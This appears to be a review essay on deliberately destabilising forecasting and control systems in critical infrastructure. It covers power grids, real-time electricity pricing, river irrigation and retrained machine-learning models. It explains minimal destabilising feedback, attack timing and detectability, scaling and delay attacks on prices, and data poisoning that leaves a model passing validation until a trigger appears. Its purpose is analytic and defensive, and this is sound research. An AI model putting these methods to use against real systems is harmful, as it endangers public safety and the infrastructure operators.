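# Deliberate destabilisation of predictive systems in critical infrastructure

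## What a predictive system is and what it means to destabilise one

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as electricity, water, transport and communications, whose failure would endanger public safety or the economy. Its operators depend on forecasts, such as those of tomorrow's electricity demand, rush-hour traffic or rainfall over a river basin. A predictive system is software whose forecasts determine, directly or through an operator, how this infrastructure runs.

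A destabilisation attack is a deliberate attempt to make a stable system unstable, so that a small disturbance grows instead of dying out. This is a more ambitious aim than making the system inaccurate or switching it off. The concern is that an attacker could tamper with the data or behaviour behind a forecast, and that the system's own reactions could then enlarge the error and cause failures far from the original tampering. Each of these steps needs its own evidence.

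### The prediction loop

Day-ahead forecasting of electricity demand is one example of a predictive system. At Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), a forecasting team starts estimating a given day's demand weeks in advance and refines the figure until about 24 hours before, according to NESO's *What does a day in the ENCC look like?* A strategy team then plans which circuits and power stations will be available. For the last four hours, an energy team balances supply and demand, minute by minute and finally second by second. It relies on the earlier teams' plans, so an early mistake can carry through to the final balancing. The forecasters use the weather, demand curves from earlier years and the calendar of events. NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?* mentions predicting when viewers would turn on their televisions for the Euro 2020 final.

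Software turns measurements from meters and weather stations into a forecast for the next day. Planners use the forecast to decide which power stations to run, and the control room acts on their plan. Meters then record how much electricity customers actually used, and that record becomes part of the historical data behind the next forecast.

The circle is a true feedback loop only if the forecast affects customers' electricity use. In a feedback loop, a system's output changes the data it later takes in. In the simplest case this doesn't happen, because a kettle draws the same power whichever power station the planners chose. But if a predicted evening peak raises the evening price, drivers may respond by charging their cars at night. Evening demand then comes in below the forecast because of the forecast, and the lower figure is used to make the next forecast. Researchers use the term "performative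 prediction" for predictions that change the outcome they predict. Operators can also close the loop more crudely by cutting customers off, since the meters then record low demand on a day when people wanted more.

### How a grid absorbs a bad forecast

A much faster loop runs alongside this daily one. All the generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step. *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a training reference from NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, treats each grid there as one large machine whose speed is the frequency, normally 60 cycles a second. The machine speeds up when supply exceeds demand and slows down when supply falls short.

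Small mismatches happen constantly and largely correct themselves. As frequency falls, many electric motors draw less energy, and speed controllers called governors increase the generators' output. Operators measure the remaining error in their own area and correct it by adjusting generation, trading with neighbours or, in some places, adjusting demand.

For larger errors, the operator keeps a reserve of generating capacity beyond the forecast demand. Suppose a grid expects demand of 30,000 megawatts and holds 1,500 in reserve. If demand turns out to be 30,800, the reserve covers the difference and customers notice nothing. If demand reaches 32,000, the grid is 500 megawatts short, and the operator's last resort is load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. *EOP-011-1 Emergency Operations*, an early version of the North American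 emergency standard, lists operator-controlled load shedding after public appeals and cuts to customers whose supply the operator may interrupt. It also calls for manual cuts to overlap as little as possible with automatic ones, because cutting off a district that has already lost power does not reduce demand any further.

An attacker who corrupts the daily forecast therefore still has the governors, the reserve and the control room to get past.

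### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A wrong forecast, an unavailable service, an unstable system and a cascade can each occur without the other three, as the hypothetical grid shows.

- **A wrong forecast.** Demand exceeds the prediction by 800 megawatts and the reserve covers it. The error costs money. Supply continues, frequency settles and no equipment fails.
- **An unavailable service.** A digger cuts the cable to one street. The street goes dark, but the national forecast is as good as it was, frequency barely moves and the fault spreads no further.
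- **An unstable system.** The forecast is right, but an automatic controller overreacts. It turns a surplus of 10 megawatts into a shortage of 12, then into a surplus of 14.4. Each swing is 1.2 times the last; engineers call such a ratio of response to signal the gain. If an operator switches the controller off in time, no customer loses supply and no equipment trips.
- **A cascade.** This is a sequence of failures in which each failure overloads or misleads the next part. Lightning takes out a line on a day of perfectly forecast demand. Its power shifts to a neighbouring line, which overloads and disconnects, and then a third line does the same. Between failures the grid is steady; the steady flow is simply too much for the next line. If the remaining lines can carry everything, the cascade stops there and every customer keeps supply.

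Grid engineers already distinguish most of these. NERC's *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2009) defines an "adverse reliability impact" by listing frequency-related instability, unplanned loss of load or generation, and cascading outages as alternatives. The definition does not mention wrong forecasts.

One outcome can lead to another. NERC (2019) warned in a petition that a failure to hold frequency can make power plants disconnect to avoid damage, which "could lead to wide-spread blackouts". But each link has its own conditions, so an experiment that makes a forecast 20% worse has demonstrated only a wrong forecast. A claim of instability also requires evidence that the loop enlarges the error, and a claim of a cascade requires evidence that equipment or decisions then fail in turn.

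### Where an attacker can enter

The loop offers four places to interfere.

| Point of entry | What the attacker changes | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Live inputs | The readings or images that the system takes in now | Adversarial perturbation, if a small change is chosen to move the output as far as possible; false data injection, if the false values are also chosen to pass the operator's checks |
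| Training data | The past records from which a model learns | Data poisoning |
| Price or feedback signal | The message that goes out to customers, or the result that comes back to the model | No settled name |
| The predicted behaviour | What people or devices actually do | Load-altering attack, if many electrical devices switch together to upset the balance of supply and demand |

These methods differ in when they take effect and how an operator might notice them. False live readings take effect at once and can contradict other instruments. Poisoned training data can lie dormant. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, point out in *SoK* (2026) that a model may pass its validation tests and misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. (SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of structured review.) Interference with behaviour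 leaves every meter reading true, so a check for false readings won't detect it.

The boundaries are not always clear. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) gives the example of slight changes to a speed sign that make an autonomous car read it as a stop sign. The camera works and its data are genuine, but the attack still belongs with the live inputs because it alters the images the model receives. The paper organises attacks around a loop of sensing, information sharing, analysis and self-configuration. This loop resembles the prediction loop, but it describes a single component of a larger system and has no separate stage for a public that reacts to forecasts.

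Assessing the danger from a point of entry requires a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. Suppose two people interfere with live inputs on the invented grid. One wants a lower bill, knows only the tariff, and can reach and change the reading of a single meter. The other wants the reserve to run out, knows every equation in the forecasting model, and can reach all the meters and change each reading by a few per cent. A result obtained for the second attacker is a useful worst case, but it does not show what the first, or any realistic outsider, could do. Much of the disagreement about how serious these attacks are arises because studies assume different attackers.

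### Attacks on the state and attacks on the dynamics

Behzadan and Munir tried to give this whole family of attacks a common mathematical form. Their subject is the complex adaptive system, a large network of parts that follow simple rules, adjust to one another and have no central controller. They describe it by one equation:

dx/dt = f(x, β)

Here x is the system's state (on a grid, the flows and the frequency), β is the environment or control input, and f is the rule for how the state changes. The system drifts back to the same normal condition from many starting points, like a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. The set of those starting points is called a basin of attraction.

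An attack on the state adds a disturbance γ to x, so that the system evolves by f(x + γ(x), β). An attack on the dynamics adds a disturbance λ to β, which gives f(x, β + λ(x, β)). In both cases the attacker wants the system to be in a condition that serves their purpose at a chosen time. Attacking the state is like pushing a marble in a bowl, which has a lasting effect if the marble goes over the rim into another basin. Attacking the dynamics is like bending the bowl, which can remove the marble's old resting place.

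This picture is helpful, but the distinction between attacking the state and attacking the dynamics is less sharp than it suggests. Behzadan and Munir let γ depend on the current state, and a push that keeps responding to the marble's position has the same effect as changing the bowl. Take the simplest stable system, dx/dt = −x, in which any deviation shrinks. If an attacker always makes x appear as −x, the rule becomes dx/dt = x and every deviation grows. By the formal definition, this is an attack on the state, even though it reverses the dynamics. The paper is also inconsistent about the distinction. Its table of sample attacks lists the triggering of cascades under dynamics, while its case study of a grid cascade describes the attack as a manipulation of the state.

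They also propose two measures based on the attacker's costs. Resilience is the minimum cost of forcing the system into an undesired condition. Vulnerability is 1 divided by the minimum cost of inflicting the greatest damage achievable, so it never exceeds 1 if costs are at least 1. The reasoning comes from computer security. No system is safe against every attack, so the defender's realistic goal is to make successful attacks costly.

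Resilience and vulnerability measure different failures. If three actions cause a first serious failure and ten cause the worst possible one, resilience is 3 and vulnerability is 1/10. A more serious problem is that the vulnerability score ignores the size of the damage. A system whose worst failure is a flickering lamp scores 1 if one action can cause it, while a system that three actions can black out entirely scores 1/3.

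Three case studies put the definitions to work, each with a reinforcement-learning program (one that learns by trial and reward) in the attacker's role.

The grid study used a standard simulated test network with 24 connection points and 38 lines. The program started without knowledge of how the network behaved, estimated its behaviour from observation, and looked for the fewest direct removals that would bring down at least eight lines. Averaged over 100 repetitions, three direct removals led to an outage of 8.6 lines, for a vulnerability of 1/3 (the paper prints 0.34). The cost counts only the removals, not the attacker's effort in observing and learning. The model also spreads a failed line's load equally over the points next to it, whereas in a real grid the electrical properties of the remaining paths determine where power flows. The attacker removes parts of the network, and the study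 does not involve an operator's forecast.

In another study, the program chose whom to remove from a dataset of Al Qaeda's leadership in order to break up the network. Four removals produced 71% fragmentation, which gives a vulnerability of 1/4. Behzadan and Munir acknowledge that they had no public ground truth to check this against.

The remaining study comes closest to a predictive system. A learning program played the video game Pong while an adversary altered the images it saw to steer it towards losing moves. Its average reward fell below that of an undisturbed player after 12 training epochs, which gives 1/12, or 0.083. In this study the false input did pass through a feedback loop, because the program learned from the results of its own misled play.

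The scores 0.34, 0.25 and 0.083 are in different units (network removals, people and training epochs), so they can't be used to compare a grid with a game or to rank the grid as the most fragile. Behzadan and Munir write that the choice of cost measure is "highly dependent on the context of analysis". Analysts could use the scores to compare two designs of the same grid under the same attack, if they agreed on the costs.

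Behzadan and Munir's 2018 companion paper, *Adversarial Exploitation of Emergent Dynamics in Smart Cities*, applies the same definitions to cities. It repeats the grid study and adds simulated road traffic, with five major junctions as possible targets and average travel time as the measure of harm. The learning program did about as well as a method other researchers had designed specifically for that problem. So the approach generalises to a second kind of network, but the study found no worse disruption than was already known. I would use the two papers as a source of definitions and worked examples, as neither measures how easily anyone could destabilise a working service.

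### What researchers still do not know about cascades

Nine years after the first of those papers, Thapa and colleagues surveyed the literature on AI risk in critical infrastructure and kept 226 sources.

Thapa and colleagues coded 157 of their sources as evidence on new capabilities for attack and defence, and only 23 as evidence on how failures spread from one system to another. A source could count under several headings, and the numbers measure published attention, not how often these things happen. They say evidence on spread is sparse because such cascades are hard to observe and validate.

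To sort the literature on spread they used ten questions. Several go to the heart of destabilisation:

- How fast do failures that pass through AI systems travel, compared with ordinary cascades?
- Under what conditions does AI amplify a failure instead of damping it?
- Which feedback loops, reinforcing or calming, operate during a cascade?
- When do protective systems make matters worse?
- What decides whether a cascade stops by itself or becomes a catastrophe?

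The review's answers to these questions are mostly conditional, though it does not label the questions unanswered. It says that AI "plausibly introduces" new connections along which failures can spread, and that manipulation of a demand forecast "may interact with protection logic". It also outlines the full chain of events that worries people in this field, in which a poisoned forecast leads to a dispatch error, protective relays disconnect equipment one after another, and several systems go down. It presents this chain as a mechanism and gives no probability for any step.

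The review names six open problems, two of which directly concern cascades. Researchers lack test environments that combine old equipment, operators' procedures and the routes by which failures spread, and that measure whether anyone contains the damage in time. They also lack dependable ways to control, during operation, what an AI component may change and when it must hand over to a safe fallback.

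The review covers frontier AI, meaning large general-purpose models and the agents built on them, as distinct from narrow AI. A program that only forecasts tomorrow's demand is narrow AI, so many of the review's conclusions apply to it only by analogy. The review's observation about research testbeds applies directly, however. They usually model a single bounded system, while real infrastructure shares data, software and power across sectors. We cannot determine from a simulated grid alone whether its failure would also cause the water supply or the telephone network to fail.

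## Proofs from control theory on how little feedback makes a system unstable

Control theory is the mathematics of systems that measure their own behaviour and correct it, such as thermostats, autopilots and the governors in a power station. It provides the strongest evidence that destabilisation attacks are possible in principle, because for some models it gives the exact size of the smallest added feedback loop that can make a stable system unstable. The models in this literature contain no demand forecast, but they are relevant to predictive systems because a forecast that changes what it predicts is part of a feedback loop of the same mathematical kind, and the fast controls that have to compensate for a bad forecast are also feedback loops.

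### A pushed swing

A playground swing hanging straight down is at equilibrium, meaning that it stays there if nobody touches it. This equilibrium is stable because, after a small push, friction shrinks each swing until the motion stops. Without friction, it would swing to the same height for ever, and the equilibrium would be on the boundary between stability and instability.

A swing has a natural rate of motion. Gentle pushes at that rate can send a child high, an effect called resonance, while the same pushes at another rate partly cancel one another. The height levels off once friction removes as much energy in each swing as the push adds. The gain at a given rate is the final size of the swing divided by the size of the push, and the peak gain is the largest gain over all rates.

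A parent who pushes a swing on a fixed schedule can therefore make it go high but cannot make it unstable. *Meanings and Applications of Structure in Networks of Dynamic Systems* (Chetty and Warnick, 2014) notes that, in general, no outside signal of limited size can destabilise a stable linear system (linear means that doubling the push doubles the response). To make the swing unstable, the parent has to watch it and push harder the higher it goes. Each push then depends on the motion caused by earlier pushes, which closes a feedback loop, and friction may never remove energy as fast as the pushes add it.

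Engineers can predict whether a small disturbance will grow by replacing the system's equations with linear ones that approximate them near an equilibrium. The motion of a linear system is a sum of basic patterns, each with an eigenvalue, a number whose real part is the rate at which the pattern grows. If all the real parts are negative, every small disturbance dies out. If any is positive, some disturbance grows. If the largest is exactly zero, the linear equations aren't enough to determine whether the original system is stable.

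### The small gain theorem

Suppose someone adds a loop to a stable system, in the form of a device that reads one of the system's signals and sends back a push that depends on the reading. By the small gain theorem, the addition cannot destabilise the system if

gain of the added loop < 1 / peak gain of the system

provided that the device is stable on its own. Both gains are the largest over all frequencies, a measure that engineers call the H∞ norm.

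A disturbance shrinks each time it goes round the loop if the two gains multiply to less than 1. With a peak gain of 10 and a device gain of 0.08, it returns at no more than 0.8 of its original size, then 0.64, then 0.512, and the sum of all the returns is finite. If the gains multiply to 1 or more, the disturbance may not fade.

Designers normally use the theorem to guard against their own errors. Since no model of a machine is exact, they use the bound to calculate how wrong the model can be before a controller might fail. Glenn and Reid (2026), in *H∞ Minimal Destabilizing Feedback for Vulnerability Analysis and Attack Design*, set out how an adversary could use the same reasoning to design an attack. For a linear system the bound is tight, meaning there is always a feedback loop, with a gain of exactly 1 divided by the peak gain, that brings the system to the boundary of instability.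 A defender who calculates the peak gain therefore also learns the minimum gain an attack needs, because any smaller loop through the same signals will fail to destabilise the system.

### How damping changes the threshold

The damped oscillator, a standard toy system, puts numbers to this. Its equation is

d²x/dt² + 2ζ dx/dt + x = w

where x is the position, w is the push and ζ is the damping ratio, which measures how quickly the swings die out. The units make the natural frequency 1, so the numbers have no physical dimensions. The peak gain from push to position is 1/(2ζ√(1 − ζ²)), as long as ζ is below about 0.7.

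| Damping ratio ζ | Each swing as a share of the one before | Peak gain | Smallest loop gain that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 73% | about 10 | about 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 28% | about 2.55 | about 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 3% | about 1.15 | about 0.87 |

Friction in this equation is a force equal to 2ζ times the speed. At the natural frequency, the greatest speed equals the greatest displacement, so a push 2ζ times the displacement cancels the friction if it comes at the right moment. This rule of thumb gives 0.1 and 0.4 for the first two rows, close to the exact values.

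More damping makes a system harder to destabilise. Raising the damping ratio ζ from 0.05 to 0.2 makes the smallest feedback that can destabilise the system almost four times as large, and the operator can add damping without knowing who might attack or when.

The attacker also has to get the timing right. In the lightly damped case, a push a sixth of a cycle early or late needs roughly twice the minimum gain. A push proportional to position, with no lag, needs a gain of 1, ten times the minimum. A push half a cycle late adds to the friction and steadies the swing.

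Oscillations grow slowly just above the threshold. If a loop pushes in proportion to speed with a gain of 0.11, each swing is about 3% larger than the last, and the motion doubles in size after about 22 swings. An operator watching for this growth may have time to act, depending on how long one swing lasts.

### Where the linear model and the real system part ways

Real systems are nonlinear, and the smallest attack leaves the linear model exactly on the stability boundary, where the eigenvalue test is inconclusive. Glenn and Reid show that a feedback loop just large enough to reach this boundary need not destabilise the underlying nonlinear system. They also prove that, for a broad class of nonlinear systems, a slightly larger version of the same loop does make the equilibrium unstable.

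Glenn and Reid concede that the second half may look obvious, but the proof must rule out the eigenvalue sliding along the boundary or turning back as the gain rises. They prove that it moves strictly to the unstable side for all sufficiently small increases in gain, though they give no general figure for how small is sufficient.

One example is an oscillator with a damping ratio of 0.5 and extra friction that grows with the cube of the speed. A feedback loop that reads the speed and pushes with a gain of 1 cancels the ordinary friction exactly. The linear model would then swing for ever, but in the nonlinear system the cubic friction remains, so the swing dies out more slowly. At a gain of 1.01 the equilibrium is unstable, as the theorem requires.

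But an unstable system here may only swing slightly. Cubic friction is negligible in a small swing and strong in a large one. With a gain of 1.01, the swing gains energy only while its speed is below 0.1 and loses energy above that. Glenn and Reid show only the instability, but a short calculation shows that the motion settles into a steady swing with a top speed of about 0.12, instead of dying out or growing without limit.

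### Vulnerable links in networks

A grid or a river can be disturbed at many points, unlike the oscillator, which has only one. Most of the earlier work is about which of those points matter.

*Vulnerable Links and Secure Architectures in the Stabilization of Networks*, a 2012 conference paper by Rai, Ward and colleagues, treats security as a robustness problem. It describes a network as exposed signals joined by links, each recording how one signal affects another. Tampering with the link from signal A to signal B can destabilise the network only if B also affects A, directly or through other signals, because otherwise the disturbance passes through only once.

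A link must lie in a feedback loop to affect stability, but that is not always enough. In one example, the return path runs along two routes of equal strength and opposite sign. The two cancel, so changing the link has no effect on stability.

Rai and colleagues also worked through a ring of three signals. The smallest destabilising gain for the system as a whole is 0.42, but an attacker confined to a single link needs about 1.67, four times as much. A defender who relies on the whole-system figure will be safe, but will overestimate an attacker with limited reach.

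They also proved that a designer can always reproduce a system's input-output behaviour without any loops among the exposed signals, and so without vulnerable links. In practice this often doesn't help. A grid operator, for example, could hardly remove the governors that hold frequency in order to have fewer loops. As Chetty and Warnick explain, some systems are unstable by nature and need feedback to stabilise them, and that feedback creates vulnerable links. They described minimising vulnerability in such systems as an open problem. They also extended the theory to several attackers at once, with and without communication between them.

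#### A river

In *A Case Study of a Systematic Attack Design Method for Critical Infrastructure* (2016), Grimsman, Chetty and colleagues applied the theory to a model of a river that feeds irrigation canals. They fitted the model to several years of measurements and represented the official who releases the water with a simple formula that corrects the gap between the desired and the observed flow.

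Only two links in the model were part of a loop: the effect of the released water on the flow downstream, and the official's response to that flow. The response was more than a hundred times more sensitive. A thought experiment in the paper shows why the human link matters. If readings arrive late, the controller keeps cutting the release after the river has dropped, and then has to make up the shortfall.

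This model comes the closest of these to a predictive system, since a person acts on data and waits a long time to see the effect. It also shows what linear analysis leaves out. River flow cannot fall below zero and gates open only so far, but Grimsman and colleagues removed these limits to make the model linear, arguing that they wanted to find sensitive places rather than the most efficient attack. That seems fair for ranking links, but the linear model is a poor basis for estimating damage because the limits determine how far the water can swing. The formula also assumes that the official keeps responding in the same way while the river behaves very oddly.

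#### A social network

Rogers, Reid and Bridges (2024), in *Destabilizing a Social Network Model via Intrinsic Feedback Vulnerabilities*, applied the theory to opinions. Their model has five people who influence one another and two fixed sources, such as news outlets, that nobody influences. Left alone, the five settle into lasting disagreement. The researchers found that the smallest change to one person's influence on another that would destabilise the group had a gain of 0.93. When they also allowed new links, including one from a person back to themselves, the minimum fell to 0.63. With a gain 0.1% above either minimum, all five opinions grew without bound, which the researchers interpret as everyone in the network becoming radicalised.

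The paper's abstract describes "comparatively minuscule adjustments in social influence", which is inconsistent with the paper's own figures for the existing link. In the model, the influence that the attacker tampers with has a peak gain of 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. The added influence is the smallest change that works, but it is still about two and a half times as strong as the influence it modifies.

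Unbounded growth is also a product of the model, because its equations are linear and set no limit on how extreme opinions can become. Rogers and colleagues call the model "quite primitive" and didn't fit it to data from real people. I take it as evidence that the method carries over to another kind of equation, but not as evidence about how the public behaves.

#### A power grid

The application to power grids is also recent. In *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids*, Tackett, Francis and colleagues (2025) trace it to a 2024 paper by Tackett and others, which was, to their knowledge, the first to describe attacks that add or modify feedback in a power system until its linear model becomes unstable. The 2025 paper simulates attacks on a standard test grid with 14 connection points. Each attack adds a loop that reads a quantity at one point and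 alters a quantity at another, so it can connect parts of the grid that otherwise interact little.

Almost all of this work comes from one circle of researchers. Sean Warnick of Brigham Young University co-wrote the papers on vulnerable links, the river and the grid defence, and the two remaining teams thank him for his guidance. Tackett and colleagues are also affiliated with the company that makes the software they used to analyse the grid. These connections don't weaken the theorems, since anyone can check a proof, but the case for a practical danger depends heavily on one group's choice of models.

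### What the attacker needs

The proofs assume that the attacker can already read one signal and alter another, continuously and fast enough to keep up with the system. Tackett and colleagues say they consider only cases in which every other defence has failed and the attacker has access to at least two points on the grid. That is a sensible starting point for designing a last line of defence, but it doesn't show how often an attacker gets so far. The feedback loop need not run through the operator's own network. In a dynamic load-altering attack, electrical devices would switch on and off in response to the grid's frequency, closing the loop through demand.

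Rai and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the exposed signals affect one another. The river study makes this assumption slightly less restrictive, because its researchers estimated their model from published measurements, so keeping the equations secret is not a dependable defence. However, the oscillator shows that timing errors can undermine an attack, and the timing has to suit a system whose behaviour may change from hour to hour. Glenn and Reid leave attacks based on incomplete information to future work, along with detection and limits on the attacker's resources.

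Limits on the push matter just as much. Suppose the attacker's device on the lightly damped oscillator has a gain of 0.11 but cannot push harder than 0.01. The motion grows at first, as the theory predicts. Once the push reaches its limit, friction grows to offset it, and the swing levels off at a little over 0.1. The equilibrium is unstable, but the disturbance stays bounded. Whether a swing of that size does harm depends on what the oscillator represents.

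Such limits can also work against the defender. A controller that keeps an unstable machine steady has limited output, and a disturbance beyond that limit can overwhelm it even though the linear model predicts stability.

An attack of minimal gain is hard to detect while it is harmless but becomes easier to detect as it grows dangerous, although Glenn and Reid describe such attacks as the "stealthiest possible". Gain is a ratio, so the attacker's signal grows with the swing. At a gain of 0.11, a swing of 0.01 comes with a signal of only 0.0011, which might disappear among ordinary measurement errors, while a swing of 1 comes with a signal of 0.11. Rai and colleagues accept that existing detectors would notice the result, but warn that serious damage or a complete shutdown could come before the operators respond.

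### From a growing swing to a blackout

These results all concern local instability, in which small disturbances near one operating condition grow. A blackout follows only if the oscillation keeps growing until some equipment reaches its limit, nobody breaks the loop first, and the failure then spreads.

Protective relays, which automatically disconnect equipment when its readings become dangerous, end the attack if they cut off the part of the grid through which the attacker's loop runs. But if they disconnect a healthy power station, they leave the rest of the grid short of supply, the danger that NERC described in its petition on frequency. A linear model does not include relays, so the theorems cannot be used to distinguish between these outcomes.

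Grid researchers sometimes assume the step from instability to cascading outages. Tackett and colleagues build it into their definition of an instability attack, in which the attacker "causes cascading outages by introducing unstable dynamics". They label each simulation run by how far its signals stray, whether the signals settle and whether the oscillations shrink. The labels do not count lost lines or customers, although Tackett and colleagues take a severe voltage dip as a near-certain sign of further instability, "normally with some form of cascading failure".

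The small gain bound is also limited for the defender, because it covers only loops added to an otherwise intact system. However well damped the grid is, the bound offers no protection against an attacker who removes lines, as the learning program did in Behzadan and Munir's grid study.

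## Proofs about predictions that change behaviour

Mathematicians have studied in detail two feedback loops in which people respond to a forecast and their response affects later forecasts. In one, electricity prices are based on predicted demand. In the other, operators retrain machine-learning models on data that their earlier models influenced. Both analyses lead to a condition much like the one in the small gain theorem, where one gain is how strongly people respond to the forecast and the other is how much the forecast changes when their behaviour does.

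### Electricity prices that follow demand

Under real-time pricing, the price customers pay changes with the wholesale market every hour or even every few minutes. The operator has to announce the price before customers decide how much to use, so it forecasts demand and sets the price at which generators will supply that amount. As with the predicted evening peak, a high forecast raises the price and reduces demand, which leads to a low forecast and a low price for the next period.

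Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, worked out when these swings die away. In their simplest model, the operator predicts that demand in the next period will equal demand in the last one. The price then follows the rule

supply at the next price = demand at the current price

The outcome depends on elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. Suppose the price is 1% above the level that balances supply and demand, demand has an elasticity of 0.5 (ignoring the minus sign) and supply has an elasticity of 1. Customers use 0.5% less, and supply falls to match when the price is 0.5% below the balancing level. The next price is therefore too low, by half the original error. If demand instead has an elasticity of 1 and supply 0.5, the next price is 2% too low, double the original error.

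Roozbehani and colleagues proved that the market is stable if the ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity stays below 1 at every price. They call the largest value of this ratio the maximal relative price elasticity.

Numbers from Tan, Krishna and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids*, show how easily a market can fail the test. They fitted a straight line to a month of supply data from New South Wales, in which supply rose by 152 megawatts for each extra dollar per megawatt-hour. They combined it with an invented demand curve on which 2,000 megawatts of demand did not vary with price and the rest had an elasticity of 0.8. Supply and demand balance at 20 dollars. Near that price, an extra dollar cuts demand by about 222 megawatts, so the ratio is 222/152, or 1.46. Even without an attack, an operator who starts at 21 dollars and follows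 the simple rule will announce 18.6, then 22.2, 17.1 and 24.8.

The condition is sufficient for stability but not always necessary. Roozbehani and colleagues write in their abstract that the system eventually becomes unstable as the ratio grows, and in their introduction they put the limit at 1. But one of their examples is stable even though the ratio reaches 2. The ratio gets that high only at prices far from the balancing price, and they use a more general measure of elasticity to prove that the market settles. A block of demand that does not react to the price steadies this market. They conclude that real-time pricing is unlikely to do much harm when a small part of the population is exposed to it, and that the concern arises when a large part is.

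A stable market can still be volatile. Their upper bound on the average fluctuation is proportional to 1/(1 − θ), where θ is the maximal relative price elasticity. Compared with a market whose customers ignore the price, the bound is twice as large at θ = 0.5 and 100 times as large at θ = 0.99. An attacker who can't destabilise such a market may therefore still cause large effects with small disturbances. In one simulated day with prices updated every five minutes, the market was about 51 times as volatile as the same market without real-time pricing. In a milder example, it was 2.3 times as volatile.

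Better forecasting did not remove the problem. Roozbehani and colleagues simulated forecasts that combined demand from several earlier periods. These could steady a market that started near its balancing price, up to a ratio of about 3, but at ratios above 1.05 they could not make it settle from every starting price.

The model does not include an attacker, congested lines or limits on generators, and it assumes that reserve is always sufficient and costs no more than ordinary generation. It can represent price swings that keep growing, but not a blackout.

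### False prices and late prices

Tan and colleagues added the attacker, but because the simple rule is often unstable by itself, they first designed a pricing scheme that works when nobody interferes. The operator compares scheduled supply with actual demand and changes the price in proportion to the gap, scaled by a step size η between 0 and 1. In the linear model, the price error in each period is 1 − 2η times the previous one. A step size of 0.5 removes the error in one period, 0.2 shrinks it gradually, and 0.8 makes it alternate in sign as it shrinks.

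They then considered an attacker who tampers with the prices that customers receive. In a scaling attack, some customers see a fixed multiple of the true price. In a delay attack, they see an old one. (A false discount message to the public is a cruder relative of the scaling attack.)

#### Scaled prices

A constant multiple changes how strongly people react when the true price moves. Let ρ be the deceived share of the price-responsive demand, and let k be the deceived customers' reaction to a change in the true price, divided by the reaction they would have had if they saw that price. Whatever the supply and demand curves near the operating point, the system remains stable if

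η < 1/(1 + ρ(k − 1))

when k is above 1, and for any step size up to 1 when k is lower. If every customer sees half the true price and demand has a constant elasticity of 0.8, k is about 1.74 and the limit is 0.57. An operator with a step size of 0.5 is safe, and one with a step size of 0.8 may not be.

Tan and colleagues conclude that a scaling attack can destabilise the system only by lowering prices. This depends on the shape of the demand curve more than their abstract suggests. On a curve of constant elasticity, customers react most strongly at low prices, so a false low price moves them to a more sensitive part of the curve. On a straight-line demand curve, they react equally at all prices, and k is the multiple itself. Their general formula then gives the opposite result, that only inflated prices can destabilise the system. A defender who checked only for suspiciously low prices would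 therefore be relying on an assumption about how customers respond to price.

#### Delayed prices

Tan and colleagues proved that an attacker who delays price signals cannot destabilise the linear model if the attack reaches half of the price-responsive demand or less, however old the prices are. In that case, the demand that responds on time is at least as large as the demand that responds late.

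Delaying prices to more than half of customers is necessary to destabilise the system but may not be enough. In one example with a step size of 0.2, where every customer received late prices, the system still settled when the prices were 11 half-hour periods old but diverged slowly at 12. With a larger step size, a shorter delay is enough. If all customers see the price from one period earlier, stability is guaranteed for any supply and demand curves only when the step size is below 0.5. The setting that corrects errors fastest in normal times is already at that limit. Tan and colleagues write that "we have to sacrifice convergence speed for resilience to attacks."

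Tan and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated local network of 1,405 houses, using real demand records for the part of consumption that does not respond to prices. They assumed that the attacker controlled the prices. When all the houses received old prices, some equipment exceeded its rated load by up to 350%. They say that in practice circuit breakers would open and cause regional blackouts, but this is an inference. In another run, with 65% of the houses affected, the swings faded enough that an operator could have thought the danger was over, but the system began to diverge again on the twelfth day as ordinary demand changed.

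The same network also failed without an attacker. Under the simple pricing rule, demand reached 10 megawatts within hours, compared with roughly 1.3 to 2.2 megawatts normally, and four lines overloaded.

The proofs assume one price for everyone, use linear approximations and cover only two rigid types of tampering. *Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids*, by Giraldo, Cárdenas and Quijano, later relaxed the last restriction by letting the attacker send any price signal, and also studied countermeasures.

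### Retraining a model on a world it has changed

Many forecasts affect behaviour without involving a price. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives the example of drivers leaving a concert. A navigation service predicts that a small country road will be fastest, many drivers take it, and the road fills up. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the idea to Morgenstern's 1928 work on economic forecasting.

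When people respond to a model, its data change and its accuracy falls. The usual remedy is to retrain it on the new data, but people then respond to the new model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, a paper that first appeared in 2020 and gave the field its name, proved when this process settles. Their condition is

ε < γ/β

and it has three ingredients:

- **Sensitivity (ε)** is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. They measure the shift as the average distance one would have to move the old data, like a pile of earth, to turn them into the new data.
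- **Strong convexity (γ)** describes the loss function, the score for errors that training tries to minimise. It is the least curvature of the loss as the model changes. A sharply curved bowl has a clear lowest point, while in a nearly flat one a slight tilt moves the lowest point a long way.
- **Smoothness (β)** is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model changes. It limits how hard a shift in the data can pull on the best model.

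The ratio β/γ therefore limits how far the trained model moves when the data move, and ε limits how far the data move when the model does. Their product, εβ/γ, is the largest possible gain around the loop.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any of the assumptions is missing. In one of their examples, a forecast of 0.5 or more produces an outcome of 0, and any lower forecast produces an outcome of 1. This could be a road that everyone avoids when it is forecast to be busy and uses otherwise. Retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. No forecast comes true, and the least bad choice is to forecast 0.5 every time, which is always off by 0.5.

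If the product is above 1, the guarantee no longer holds, but the system may still be stable. This is because sensitivity measures only the size of people's response, while the outcome also depends on its direction.

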